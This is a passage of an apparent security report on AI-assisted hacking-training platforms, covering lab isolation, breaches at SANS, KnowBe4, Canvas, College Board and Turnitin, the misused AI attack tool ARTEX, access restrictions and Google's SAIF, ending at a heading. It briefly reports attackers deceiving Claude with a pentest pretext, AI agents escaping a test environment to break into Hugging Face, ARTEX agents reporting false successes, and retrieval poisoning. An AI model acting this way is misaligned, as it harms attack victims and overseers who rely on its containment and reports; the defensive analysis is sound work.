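Labs that teach the risks of broad permissions cannot be secured by narrowing those permissions, so they have to rely mainly on a separate account to limit damage. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026) offers more than 100 deliberately vulnerable AWS environments, some with administrator users and overly permissive roles. Datadog tells users to deploy the labs only in a dedicated account, ideally in a separate AWS organisation, to set billing alerts, and to destroy everything afterwards. Most exercises need only one account, but those about moving between accounts need two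 or three. A planned hosted version would spare learners from opening their own accounts and make the host responsible for containing any damage.

A practice lab is riskiest in an organisation's AWS management account, which controls all its other accounts, because it could expose the whole organisation. Datadog found that 14% of organisations run machines in their management account, up from 9% a year earlier.

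Customers can also restrict a role to one network, so that stolen keys don't work elsewhere. Immersive does something similar with its AI access keys. In Datadog's sample, 55% of organisations use restrictions of this general kind on AWS, up from 40% in 2025. An intruder could still use the keys from the lab machine itself, so this measure works best when the role has few permissions.

Blocking outbound traffic would have stopped much of what Pentera found. The intruders' script downloaded its miner from the code-sharing site GitHub and other tools from Dropbox, and the miner had to contact a mining service. But blocking outbound traffic wouldn't necessarily stop credential theft. An intruder who controls a website can make it display the credentials in a page, which is sent over the same connection that learners use. A filter at the edge of the network also doesn't block requests to the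 metadata service, because that service runs locally.

Blocking outbound traffic interferes most with exercises in which the target machine connects back to the learner's machine. Teachers can keep these exercises by allowing outbound traffic only to the learner's machine and installing the necessary software in advance.

Automatic expiry deals with forgotten machines, such as one left over from an old demonstration, but it does little to protect a lab that is open to the internet during a lesson. Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report* (2023) describes a test in which a decoy web server received its first visitor within three minutes. That figure is for a visit rather than a break-in, but an hour's lesson could give an attacker enough time to find a lab and break into it.

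Rebuilding a compromised lab requires replacing the whole machine. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a study of automated vulnerability scanning, researchers reset DVWA before each run by restoring its database. This is quick and suits an experiment on a local computer, but on an open lab it would leave behind any web shell in the uploads folder, because DVWA keeps uploaded files on the machine itself. Even a full rebuild won't remove an identity an intruder has created elsewhere in the cloud account.

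Monitoring works best when it looks for activity that no exercise requires. A sudden rise in the cloud bill, for example, suggests cryptocurrency mining. Jason Soroko, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends planting "canaries", decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone uses them. They should be outside the exercise, or curious students will often set them off.

Nivedita Murthy of the security company Black Duck, quoted in Security Magazine, advises organisations to review each training application and give teams a verified internal copy. Reviewers should confirm that the application contains only its documented vulnerabilities, since an unexpected flaw is easy to mistake for part of the lesson.

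These measures do not protect a lab that its owner has forgotten, so Pentera recommends that organisations search for their own exposed systems with the same search engines that attackers use. Its published search tool, SigInt, uses language models to work out how to recognise an application and then looks for copies online. Universities can use SigInt to find their abandoned labs, but attackers can use it to find them too.

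## Breaches of training companies and learning platforms

Internet scans can find a neglected lab, but they reveal little about break-ins at the companies that run training platforms. Breach reports establish that these break-ins happened, but most of the details come from the breached company, which has reasons to understate the damage.

The SANS Institute and KnowBe4 sell security training, so their cases apply most directly to an AI security-training platform. Canvas, the College Board and Turnitin serve education in general. Like a training platform, they have accounts and support staff, but they have no practice labs.

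### A phishing email at the SANS Institute

In 2020 SANS lost personal data because an employee fell for a phishing email. *SANS Institute Says Multiple Employees Targeted in Recent Attack* (Winant, 2020) relays a news report that the attackers wrote to several employees on 24 July and fooled one. That person installed a malicious Office 365 add-in that created a rule forwarding emails to an outside address, according to SANS Institute's *SANS Data Incident 2020 Indicators of Compromise* (2020). ITPro's *Cyber security training firm SANS Institute suffers data breach* calls the method "consent phishing". The victim gives an application permission to use the account, so the attacker does not need the password.

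The mail rule sent out 513 emails. SANS said most were harmless, but they included up to 28,000 records of personal data. The records contained no passwords or financial data, according to *SANS Institute, victim of an information leak due to a phishing attack* (2020) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. SANS found the rule on 6 August, 13 days after the phishing email, while reviewing its automatic mail rules. All these figures come from SANS, which used its own instructors for the forensic analysis.

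### A North Korean hire on KnowBe4's AI team

In July 2024 KnowBe4 discovered that a software engineer it had just hired for its internal AI team was a North Korean operative. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), by the company's founder, describes how the applicant used a real American's stolen identity and a stock photo altered with AI, and passed four video interviews, a background check and a reference check.

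KnowBe4 sent the new employee a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The first alerts came at 9:55 pm on 15 July. When the security team asked about them, the employee claimed to be fixing a slow router, said a phone call was impossible and then stopped answering. The team isolated the laptop at about 10:20 pm. New employees had no access to production systems, and Sjouwerman says the intruder took no data. KnowBe4 shared its evidence with the FBI and the security company Mandiant, but the public account comes from KnowBe4 itself.

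Detection software caught the malware after the hiring checks had missed the false identity. CyberScoop's *Cyber firm KnowBe4 hired a fake IT worker from North Korea* quotes KnowBe4's security chief, Brian Jack, as saying that "not a lot" had changed in the company's security controls because they had worked. The company did tighten its identity checks. Jack's confidence in the controls is reasonable for an intruder this easy to notice, but less so for a patient one. Sjouwerman says that fake workers of this kind usually do the job and send much of their pay to North Korea. Someone who did good work and installed nothing suspicious might have stayed long enough to get wider access.

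KnowBe4 doesn't say what the AI team builds, so any account of what such an insider could eventually have reached is inference. An engineer who maintains an AI tutor would probably need its system prompt, the keys to the model account, the documents it retrieves and some conversation logs. With those, an insider could read learners' questions or change what the tutor teaches. Adding a handful of false documents, as in the PoisonedRAG experiment, would be easy for someone whose job is to update the document store. KnowBe4's most valuable target may be the servers that send simulated phishing, because customers' mail filters let those messages through, but an engineer on an internal AI team might have no access to those servers.

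### A support ticket at Canvas

Schools use Canvas, a learning management system, to run courses and exchange messages with students. Its owner, Instructure, explained the spring 2026 attack in a webinar for customers. The clearest summary is in Hill's *A Technical Deep Dive Is Not a Crisis Response*. Both parts of the attack used cross-site scripting, in which a website is made to run an attacker's code in someone else's browser.

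1. On 22 April, someone with a free teacher account sent Instructure a support ticket linked to a file with hidden code.
2. On 25 April, a customer service representative opened the ticket. The code ran in the browser with the representative's privileges.
3. From 28 to 30 April, the attacker used those privileges to copy data through Canvas's programming interfaces.
4. Instructure noticed on 29 April and had cut off the access by 30 April.
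5. On 7 May, the attacker used a second flaw, in the discussion feature, to display a ransom note on roughly 300 accounts.

Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) lists usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages among the stolen data. The company says none of these fields is "intended to include" passwords, grades or health information, but the messages could still contain them because students can write anything there.

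Instructure stopped the second attack after about ten minutes, thanks to monitoring it had added after the first. It then took Canvas offline during final exams and restored it by 9 May. On 6 May it had told customers there was no ongoing unauthorised activity. Its security chief later said the second flaw let the attacker bypass the earlier fix. Hill suspects that Instructure patched one flaw without looking properly for similar ones.

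Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026), from the US Department of Education, took the incident as a warning about accounts without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This is sound general advice, but a second check at login wouldn't have stopped the ticket attack, because the code ran after the representative had logged in. Helme (2026), in *The Instructure Canvas Breach 2026*, recommends asking staff to prove their identity again before they access many customers' data. Helme also advises companies to display users' files on a separate web address where staff logins don't apply. (Helme's company sells monitoring for another of the recommended defences, a browser setting that blocks unapproved code.)

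Instructure hasn't explained how a single representative's session could reach data from thousands of institutions. Helme thinks the most likely reason is that support staff had broad access, but says this is a guess. The security company CrowdStrike investigated for Instructure, but its interim findings went only to subscribing institutions, according to Internet2's *Ongoing Instructure Security Incident and NET+ Support*.

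A security-training platform could easily have the same weakness. Hack The Box and Skillable record AI conversations, and their staff presumably read some of them. Students learning about cross-site scripting will paste working attack code into those chats. If the software for reading the logs ran that code instead of displaying it, a student's question could do what the Canvas ticket did. There is no sign that either company's software has this flaw, but it is worth testing for.

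Filtering out such code can cause problems even on an ordinary platform. Instructure said that some firewall rules against cross-site scripting interfere with legitimate teaching tools that schools connect to Canvas. The same rules would block coursework on a hacking course.

### The 275 million figure and the settlement

The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for the Canvas attack, but its figures varied. Techzine's *ShinyHunters claims Instructure breach, data from 275M users stolen* reports one claim of 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools and another of more than 240 million records from almost 15,000 institutions. The news site BleepingComputer could not verify the scale, and Instructure's fact sheet gives no total.

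Canvas has 30 million active users, according to EdSurge. If the claim of 275 million is accurate, it must include many former users or count some people several times. Others have repeated the number less carefully. In July, Center for Internet Security's *Free Security Resources K-12 Districts Need Post Canvas* (2026) described an attack that had accessed the data of about 275 million users. Helme, though cautious about the technical details, says 275 million students use Canvas.

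Instructure then made a deal with the attackers. According to EdSurge, the company said it had got the data back, along with digital confirmation of its destruction and a promise that nobody would extort its customers. The confirmation can't rule out another copy, and Instructure admits that there is "never complete certainty" with criminals.

Reports conflict on whether Instructure paid, and a payment is plausible but unconfirmed. Education Week (2026) says the company gave no details, including on payment. Computer Weekly's *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (2026) states as fact that Instructure paid an undisclosed sum, but the article repeatedly misnames the company "Infrastructure". Helme mentions an alleged ransom of $10 million.

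Infosecurity Magazine's *CMC Releases Analysis and Guidance for Education Sector After Canvas Data Breach* (2026) reports findings from the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which measures the impact of major cyber incidents. The centre found that the breach affected about 160 British institutions, and it found no evidence that the attackers moved into the institutions' own systems. The estimated cost was below £10 million, where the centre's lowest category starts. The centre thinks universities coped partly because people still do the teaching and had other ways to do it. A platform that runs its tutor, labs and marking online would have fewer alternatives.

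### The College Board and Turnitin investigations

Turnitin, which checks students' papers for plagiarism and AI writing, told customers about a breach on 23 November 2026. The College Board, which runs the SAT college admissions test, announced one on 27 November. Both investigations are still open. The table draws on the latest statements, which are College Board (2026), dated 2 December, and *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026* (Caren, 2026).

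| | What the organisation has confirmed | What remains undisclosed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| College Board | Intruders reached the systems for creating accounts and submitting financial aid applications. They saw basic information about some users and started some password resets. | The exact way in, the number of accounts, the dates of the attack and its detection |
| Turnitin | Intruders exploited application flaws between 1 October and 23 November. | The nature of the flaws, the number of people affected, whose names and email addresses the intruders saw |

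The College Board has found no evidence that anyone improperly accessed test scores or test content. It disabled affected accounts, reset passwords and required a one-time code at every login. It also shut off account creation and the financial aid application, although some aid deadlines fell on 1 December. WFTV's *Nonprofit that runs the SAT says some of its student accounts were* quotes spokesperson Massie Ritsch as saying the organisation has found no further unauthorised activity.

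Ritsch also said early findings suggest the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking tool, according to The Straits Times' *Cyberattack on SAT administrator College Board exposed user data, organisation says*. Otto (2026), in *College Board limits services as it investigates security incident*, reports more cautiously that the attackers may have used ARTEX or another autonomous tool. The FBI has not publicly confirmed a link.

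*College Board Breached By ‘Sophisticated AI Tools’* (Gantert, 2026) cites a BleepingComputer report that intruders also breached a supplier that stores submitted aid applications, and that the College Board believes the two incidents are linked. The supplier's breach may prove more serious, because the applications can contain details of a family's income and taxes, which would be far more useful to a criminal than names and email addresses. Ritsch said investigators were still assessing the effect on applicants.

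At Turnitin, intruders had access at some point during a period of more than seven weeks. Caren writes that the company has identified and closed the routes they used, and that it has "no indication" that the intruders accessed students' papers. Hill's criticism of Instructure, that a lack of evidence that something happened is not proof that it didn't, applies here too. Kroll, a security company that Turnitin hired, is due to send each affected institution the details by 14 December. Higher Ed Dive says it is unclear whether the two breaches are related.

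The College Board case is more relevant to training platforms than the Turnitin case, because nearly all training platforms let strangers create accounts and reset passwords. Turnitin has disclosed too little about its flaws for an operator to check for the same ones.

### Why AI models hardly appear in these cases

None of the five organisations has reported an attack on an AI model. Where AI appears at all, it mostly helped the attacker.

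| Case | What the attacker exploited | Delay before detection | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS | An employee's mistake | 13 days | None |
| KnowBe4 | The hiring process | Almost none once the laptop arrived | Altered the applicant's photo |
| Canvas, April | A free account and a website flaw | 4 days after the code ran | None |
| Canvas, May | A free account and a second flaw | About 10 minutes | None |
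| College Board | Unknown | Unknown | Probably carried out part of the attack |
| Turnitin | Application flaws | Up to 53 days | None |

Part of the explanation is probably that ordinary routes are more profitable. A criminal who wants personal data in bulk can get it from a mailbox or a support representative's session. Tricking SENSAI would yield little, because it sees one student's work at a time and holds no answer key. People and suppliers also give attackers several chances to get in. ShinyHunters had already claimed a breach of Instructure's customer database at the software company Salesforce in September 2025, and Hill describes that breach as social engineering, or tricking people into giving access.

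The cases also reflect what companies can detect. Security teams have tools that look for malware and unusual downloads, and companies must often report the theft of personal data. A tutor that gives away a solution or recommends unsafe code triggers neither an alert nor a duty to report. The conversation looks like tutoring, and the student may not know that anything is wrong. Tompkins and colleagues found the solutions that SENSAI had given away only because they looked for them.

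The SANS breach happened more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it isn't evidence that attackers prefer targeting people to targeting chatbots. KnowBe4's intruder never reached a working AI system. The other three cases are from 2026, all at general education companies. Instructure sells AI features under the name IgniteAI, which its *Security Incident Update & FAQs* page advertises, but the attackers used a support ticket. Turnitin's phrase "certain application functionalities" is vague enough that it could include an AI feature.

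Five well-known cases can't show how common any kind of attack is. But staff accounts, support software and suppliers have failed at companies with more money than most training platforms, which justifies securing those three before spending heavily on defending the AI tutor against exotic attacks. The cases are much weaker evidence that AI tutors are safe.

AI may also make ordinary attacks faster. According to Gantert, the FBI has seen attackers with ARTEX go from identifying a target to gaining elevated access in less than three hours. A periodic review of mail rules exposed the SANS intruder after 13 days, which would be far too slow against such an attack. Instructure's ten-minute response in May would have been fast enough, but the company built the monitoring behind it only after the first theft.

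## Practice environments and tools used for real attacks

The College Board's attackers probably used ARTEX, a hacking tool that began as software for authorised security testing. The tool is an example of dual use, since people could misuse it without breaking into a training platform.

Hardly anyone disputes that practice environments and tools can be used for real attacks, but it is much harder to show that a particular one contributed to a particular attack. The evidence comes mainly from a Chinese cyber range described in leaked files, a Chinese student contest with unusual paperwork, and ARTEX. It is strongest for ARTEX, which is also the least like a training platform of the three.

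### Expedition Cloud

In February 2026, The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* described Expedition Cloud, a platform where attackers practise on copies of foreign networks. CyberPeace, a Chinese security company with links to the government and military, developed it. *Critical strike*, a post on the blog NetAskari, had reported on the leaked documents first.

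An exercise has four stages:

1. Staff build a target from a template that imitates a real network. The templates cover power, energy transmission, transport and smart homes, and the customer wanted them to resemble the systems of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina.
2. A reconnaissance group maps the copy, looking for exposed services and possible ways in.
3. An attack group uses the map to choose an entry point and a route to its objective.
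4. The platform records the network traffic, system activity and operators' decisions, so analysts can replay the attack and compare it with other attempts.

According to The Record, these recordings are the main product, ahead of any skill the operators gain. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne and Allar Vallaots, who helps run the Estonian range used in a NATO exercise, expect such recordings to help automate attacks. But neither account of the leak describes an AI model trained on the recordings.

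The Record found no specified role for defenders, but NetAskari describes a diagram that lists "red/blue team confrontations", in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends. The files date back to 2021, so the original design apparently allowed for some defence, even if the exercises in the leaked files are offensive.

The leak also shows how a training platform's own files can be exposed. CyberPeace's designers put the attack tools and recordings on an internal network and controlled its links to the outside with devices that pass data in only one direction. These measures did not protect the files on a developer's personal computer, which was infected with several kinds of malware. The malware apparently sent the files to an unsecured file server, where outsiders found them. A commercial training company could lose its exercise designs and source code in the same way, however well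 it isolates its labs.

Experts who spoke to The Record were highly confident that the files are genuine, and Cary said they must have been made for a state customer. The files do not name the customer, but the experts suggested it could be an army unit or a regional office of one of two security ministries. CyberPeace may also have sold the platform to several customers.

NetAskari identifies the customer as the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. The evidence includes a photographed brief with no letterhead or signature, a contact list for one of the ministry's research departments, and an internet address once linked to the Sichuan police. The ministry is a reasonable guess, but the contact list could reflect other business with the ministry.

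The files also don't show that anyone attacked a real network after rehearsing on its copy, and they describe no specific missions. But the brief requires 200 machines spread around the world and hidden communication lines that would make attacks hard to trace, which suggests the range was meant for more than practice. A range used only to attack copied networks would have little use for these, although the customer may have wanted to conceal the range itself.

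Expedition Cloud is therefore good evidence that part of the Chinese state wanted to rehearse attacks on other countries' infrastructure, but weak evidence about whether any attacks followed. Unlike a commercial training platform, it has no public accounts or AI tutor. But some commercial ranges also copy real networks, and a thief or insider could use those copies to rehearse attacks too.

### The Zhujian Cup

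CyberPeace also supplies ranges for hacking contests. In *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa (2024) identified 54 annual contests in China, most of which use a range from CyberPeace or its competitor Integrity Tech. They could not find a range supplier for one contest, the Zhujian Cup, and they suspect that the students competing in it attacked a real intelligence target.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research, held the contest on 30 and 31 December 2023. About 200 students from 29 universities took part. Each had to sign a pledge not to disrupt the target's service, to help delete any data they took, and to remove any backdoors they had uploaded. They also promised secrecy and accepted legal responsibility if a leak harmed the organiser or the country.

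Most of these promises would be unnecessary in an ordinary contest, because the organiser builds a network for the event and can wipe it afterwards. The pledge is therefore fairly strong evidence that the students attacked a live system, but it is little evidence of who owned that system. It refers to "authorized attack targets", and a Chinese organisation could have agreed to let students test its network. Professional testers also agree to remove what they leave behind.

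The other signs are weaker:

| Sign | Why it looks suspicious | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political background check | It resembles the checks on Chinese government employees | The university does classified work and may check participants routinely |
| No accounts by participants | Contestants usually publish their solutions | The owner of a live network would want secrecy too |
| New Year weekend | Defenders abroad might be on holiday | Students are free at weekends |
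| No known range supplier | There may have been no range | Some contests build their own |

A secret test of a Chinese network, done with its owner's consent, would also explain most of these signs, so several of them together are weaker evidence of a real attack than they seem. Cary and Benincasa acknowledge that there is "no conclusive proof" that the students attacked an intelligence target. Both were also among the experts who commented on Expedition Cloud for The Record, so the two cases depend partly on the same people's judgement.

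There is more evidence that contests have helped real operations indirectly, by supplying people and methods for attacks carried out elsewhere. SentinelOne's *LABScon24 Replay*, which presents a talk on the same research, says that the Chinese hacking group APT40 used contests at Hainan University to recruit hackers and find vulnerabilities. It also says that a regional branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, received vulnerabilities from another contest, the Tianfu Cup.

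CTFWar, a contest with its own training website, is closer to a commercial platform. Registered users have profiles that list their skills, points and past contests. The Ministry of State Security helped found the institution that oversees CTFWar, and Cary and Benincasa think the profiles probably help the ministry spot recruits. A state that helps run a training platform could therefore use learners' records without stealing them.

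A range supplier can also take part in attacks. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized control of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that Integrity Tech ran. US agencies said the botnet had affected more than 260,000 devices by June 2024. Integrity Tech also operates the ranges for at least 26 of China's recurring contests. Cary and Benincasa think its experience running ranges probably helped its attacks, but say it is unclear how much.

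### ARTEX

A software developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. The tool is intended for authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks that the target's owner has agreed to), not teaching. An operator enters instructions in a web console, and several AI agents turn them into tasks using an outside model such as GPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

The FBI published a notice about ARTEX on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the notice says attackers had used the tool since at least August, so misuse began within weeks of its release. The FBI gave three figures for the scale:

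- Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.
- After a break-in at the software company ConnectWise, attackers tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 customer organisations.
- Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet by early November.

Accounts differ on whether the attackers gained access to the organisations in the second figure. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise "enabled access" to them. The FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers only to "attempted authentication". IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026) also points out that these were not 2,250 confirmed breaches.

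The number of ARTEX consoles is a poor guide to the number of criminals, because legitimate testers use ARTEX too. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 machines with an exposed console, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which could belong to a handful of operators. But scans miss any console behind a firewall.

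Investigators have described very different users of these tools. CrowdStrike linked the South Korean thefts with moderate confidence to an attacker motivated by money. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

There is strong evidence that attackers used ARTEX, but only weak evidence that they needed it. A state-aligned group could probably have attacked ConnectWise's customers without it, though perhaps more slowly. The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated intrusions. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that ARTEX's agents ran large attacks for a few hundred dollars with little human input, but also failed at tasks and reported successes that had not happened.

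Amazon had moderate confidence that attackers used ARTEX to search for keys to commercial AI models. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded the searches between 3 October and 5 November, and that the attackers used stolen keys to pay for more searching. Any training platform that rents a model for its AI tutor has such a key.

A training platform would create a similar risk if it gave learners an attack agent to download. An agent that stays on the operator's servers and can reach only the learner's assigned lab is easier to control, provided the isolation works. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

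### Whether to restrict access

The argument for restricting these platforms begins with their main selling point, that people learn hacking by doing it. If practice helps defenders turn knowledge into skill, it also helps attackers. An AI tutor may help them further, because a beginner who gets stuck halfway through an attack can ask it for help at any hour.

Cary told The Record that attackers who have rehearsed on a copy of a target's network need less time in the real one, so its defenders have less time to notice them. Automated tools also help attackers by doing some of the work that would otherwise take skill. A platform's operator can't see what learners do with their skills elsewhere, so it can act against misuse only before it teaches them.

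Turning someone away from beginners' exercises does little to keep the knowledge from them, because it is already public. DVWA is free to download, and Pentera's scan found many practice applications open to strangers, so a person refused by one platform can learn the basics of breaking into a database from another site the same afternoon. This reasoning doesn't apply to a copy of a particular power company's network, which nobody can download.

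Another reply is that defenders need the practice. In an older survey, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built or were building ranges. It expected those ranges to improve China's defences as well as its attacks. If other countries restricted their own ranges, their defenders would lose practice while China's attackers kept theirs. Small organisations, such as local hospitals, would lose the most because they can't build their own ranges. This argument supports keeping platforms open to defenders, which an operator could do while still checking who its customers are.

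The third reply is that attackers can use other tools. Underhill (2026), in *AWS Threat Intel Finds 600+ FortiGate Devices Hit*, describes an unsophisticated criminal who used commercial AI tools to compromise more than 600 network security devices in 55 countries. The criminal got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, without exploiting a software vulnerability. Censys also found CyberStrikeAI, a tool similar to ARTEX, on 70 of the machines that ran ARTEX.

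But finding two tools on one machine might mean that attackers use them together, in which case neither fully replaces the other. Attackers also took up ARTEX quickly, which suggests that it offered something the older tools lacked, even if only convenience. The benefit of a restriction depends on how much worse the attacker's next best option is, and none of these cases measures that.

Together, the replies make a strong case against restricting ordinary hacking courses, but a much weaker one against restricting copies of real networks and tools that carry out attacks on their own.

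### Vetting, usage rules and withheld content

Vetting people's identities before giving them access can keep out an anonymous criminal, and it helps investigators later because the operator knows who held each account. It works less well against someone with a good false identity, like KnowBe4's North Korean hire, and it can't predict what an honest student will do in five years. It would also burden a public course such as pwn.college, where most learners come from outside the university.

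Vetting also protects only what the operator wants to protect. The Zhujian Cup's organizers vetted students more closely than most commercial platforms do, asking about their relatives and political conduct. If Cary and Benincasa's suspicion is correct, those checks helped keep an attack secret.

Usage rules state what people may do once they have access. These rules are hard to enforce outside the platform, as TryHackMe admits about its own policy. ARTEX's developer stated that the tool was for authorised testing, but this had no visible effect on the people who misused it.

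Rules are especially weak when they depend on what users say about themselves. Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that deceived Anthropic's model Claude in 2025 by posing as a security company doing defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of an operation against about 30 organisations. Attackers who use ARTEX can instead choose a less cautious model. The FBI found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because these had no observable guardrails when the work was presented as penetration testing.

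Rules are more useful inside a platform, where the operator can check the logs and close accounts.

Withholding content means not releasing a tool, a technique or a copy of a network, or releasing it only to some people. Timing matters because others can copy anything that has been released. The original copy of ARTEX disappeared from GitHub on 8 October, and *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) quotes the developer's announcement that there would be no further public releases. By then others had made their own versions, and the FBI has since noted archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. An operator that hosts an exercise or an AI agent on its own servers can still withdraw it, although learners keep whatever they have learned or copied.

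| Misuse | Vetting | Usage rules | Withheld content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner attacks a stranger's server from home | Helps investigators afterwards | Deter some people | Little effect if the technique is public |
| A learner attacks others from a lab | Identifies the learner | Justify closing the account | Little effect |
| A criminal uses a downloadable attack tool | Fails once an approved user shares a copy | Little effect | Works only before release |
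| An outsider rehearses on a copy of a real network | Works unless the outsider has a false identity or a stolen account | Little effect | Works if the copy stays private |
| A state builds its own range | No effect | No effect | Denies it the operator's own material |

For the case in the second row, blocking the lab's outbound traffic would do more than any of the three measures. For the case in the last row, an outside operator can do almost nothing.

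An operator can therefore leave beginners' labs open to anyone and save stricter measures for a few items. An autonomous attack agent is safer as a hosted service than as a download. A copy of a customer's network should be available only to people that customer has approved, and the operator should guard the copy's design files as carefully as the customer guards the original network, including on developers' own computers.

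## What Google's Secure AI Framework asks of a training platform

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is voluntary and lists risks and controls for AI systems. The operator of a training platform has to follow it only if a contract or the operator's own policy requires it. For example, a university might write parts of SAIF into its contract with the supplier of an AI tutor. Without such a requirement, the operator can choose which parts to follow.

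### From six principles to two risk maps

Google released SAIF on 8 June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). In the launch announcement, Google called it a conceptual framework and gave it six core elements:

1. Extend ordinary protections, such as secure infrastructure and input checks, to AI systems.
2. Monitor what goes into and comes out of AI models, and include AI in plans for detecting and responding to attacks.
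3. Automate defences, because attackers will probably use AI to work on a larger scale.
4. Use the same controls across the whole organisation.
5. Keep testing the controls and use the results to improve them.
6. Assess each AI system's risks as part of the business process it serves.

Techzine's *Google's Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* remarked that much of the framework was familiar from conventional software development. That isn't necessarily a weakness, since intruders got in through a mailbox at SANS and a support ticket at Instructure. But the principles are too broad to give an operator much to act on.

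Google added detail to the framework in October 2024, when it launched a website with an interactive risk map and a questionnaire. *SAIF Risk Assessment* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) presented the questionnaire as a way to turn the framework into a checklist. In September 2025 Google gave the risk map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group it had helped to form the year before, according to CoSAI's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). The following month Google announced SAIF 2.0, which covers AI agents. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) set out its three principles: agents need well-defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe.

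There are now two versions of the map. The one on Google's website divides responsibility between two roles, and the site still offers the questionnaire. CoSAI's version uses seven roles, and CoSAI has archived the questionnaire. The questionnaire's replacement shows people the risks and controls for their role but doesn't give a score.

### Four components and two roles

The risk map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. Suppose a platform's tutor uses a model rented from an outside company, searches a store of course documents and can run commands in a learner's practice lab. Google's *SAIF risk map components* would place its parts roughly as follows:

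| Component | What it includes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources, filtering, training data | The model maker's training data |
| Infrastructure | Code, training, storage, model servers | Mostly the model maker's systems |
| Model | The model, plus checks on its input and output | The rented model and the platform's guardrails |
| Application | The product and any agents it uses | The chat window and the tool that runs commands |

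The document store appears on a second diagram, for agents. Neither diagram has a place for the practice labs.

Google calls the two roles "model creators" and "model consumers". Creators train or fine-tune models, and consumers build products with them. The operator in the example is a consumer, but Google's *SAIF Map* counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a creator, even if nobody else uses the result.

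An operator's workload depends on whether it rents, stores or creates its model. Google's *Controls* lists 24 controls, of which 17 apply to a platform that rents its model. Four more apply if the platform stores a model, and the last three apply only to model creators. All 24 therefore apply to a platform that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it.

Google's *Risks* defines 15 risks and matches each with controls and with the role that can reduce it. These five matter most for the example:

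| Risk | Controls | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data sanitisation, plus the four controls in the next row | Creator |
| Model source tampering | Secure-by-default tools, integrity checks, access limits, an inventory | Creator |
| Prompt injection | Input checks, output checks, adversarial training and testing | Both |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Privacy-enhancing technologies, user data management, output checks | Both |
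| Rogue actions | Agent permissions, user approval, output checks | Consumer |

Google treats excessive agent permissions mainly as a factor that makes rogue actions more likely and more harmful, and does not include them as a separate risk on this list.

### Data poisoning and the document store

An operator that rents a model can't inspect or clean its training data, but can ask the model's maker how it screens data and test the model before students use it.

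An operator who fine-tunes a model also needs to check the training data. If it trains the tutor on solutions from freelance exercise authors, an engineer should check before each training run that every solution came from a known author, that a reviewer approved it and that nobody has changed it since. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* recommends recording where data came from and how people or programs have changed it. Staff can then find the affected models if an author turns out to be malicious. The primer also warns that people can corrupt a model by rewarding wrong answers, so learners' ratings of the tutor need the same checks if the operator trains on them.

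The document store is harder to fit into the framework. Google defines data poisoning as a change to data used in training or retraining, and nobody trains the model on these documents. Google's *Focus on Agents* names poisoning as the main risk to retrieved content, but its three agent controls govern what an agent may do, when it needs approval and what it records, and none of them checks the documents. Google also asks consumers to keep an inventory, limit access and check integrity only if they store models. An operator with thousands of documents and no model could conclude that it isn't responsible for preventing poisoning, even though the PoisonedRAG attack needed only five short texts per question.

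Completing Google's *Risk Self Assessment* questionnaire would not correct this impression. Its questions about poisoning concern data for training, tuning or evaluation, and none of its 13 questions mentions retrieved documents.

The operator should apply the creator's controls to the store anyway:

- For the inventory, content staff record each document's author, source and date.
- For access limits, only a few people can publish documents, and a customer's own documents reach only that customer's learners.
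- For integrity checks, the software stores a fingerprint of each approved file and rejects the file if the fingerprint no longer matches.
- For sanitisation, a second person reads each new document, then asks the tutor the questions students usually ask about that exercise.

The last of the four tasks takes the most staff time, but it is the only one likely to catch a false document from an employee who is allowed to publish.

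### Tampering with the model and its software

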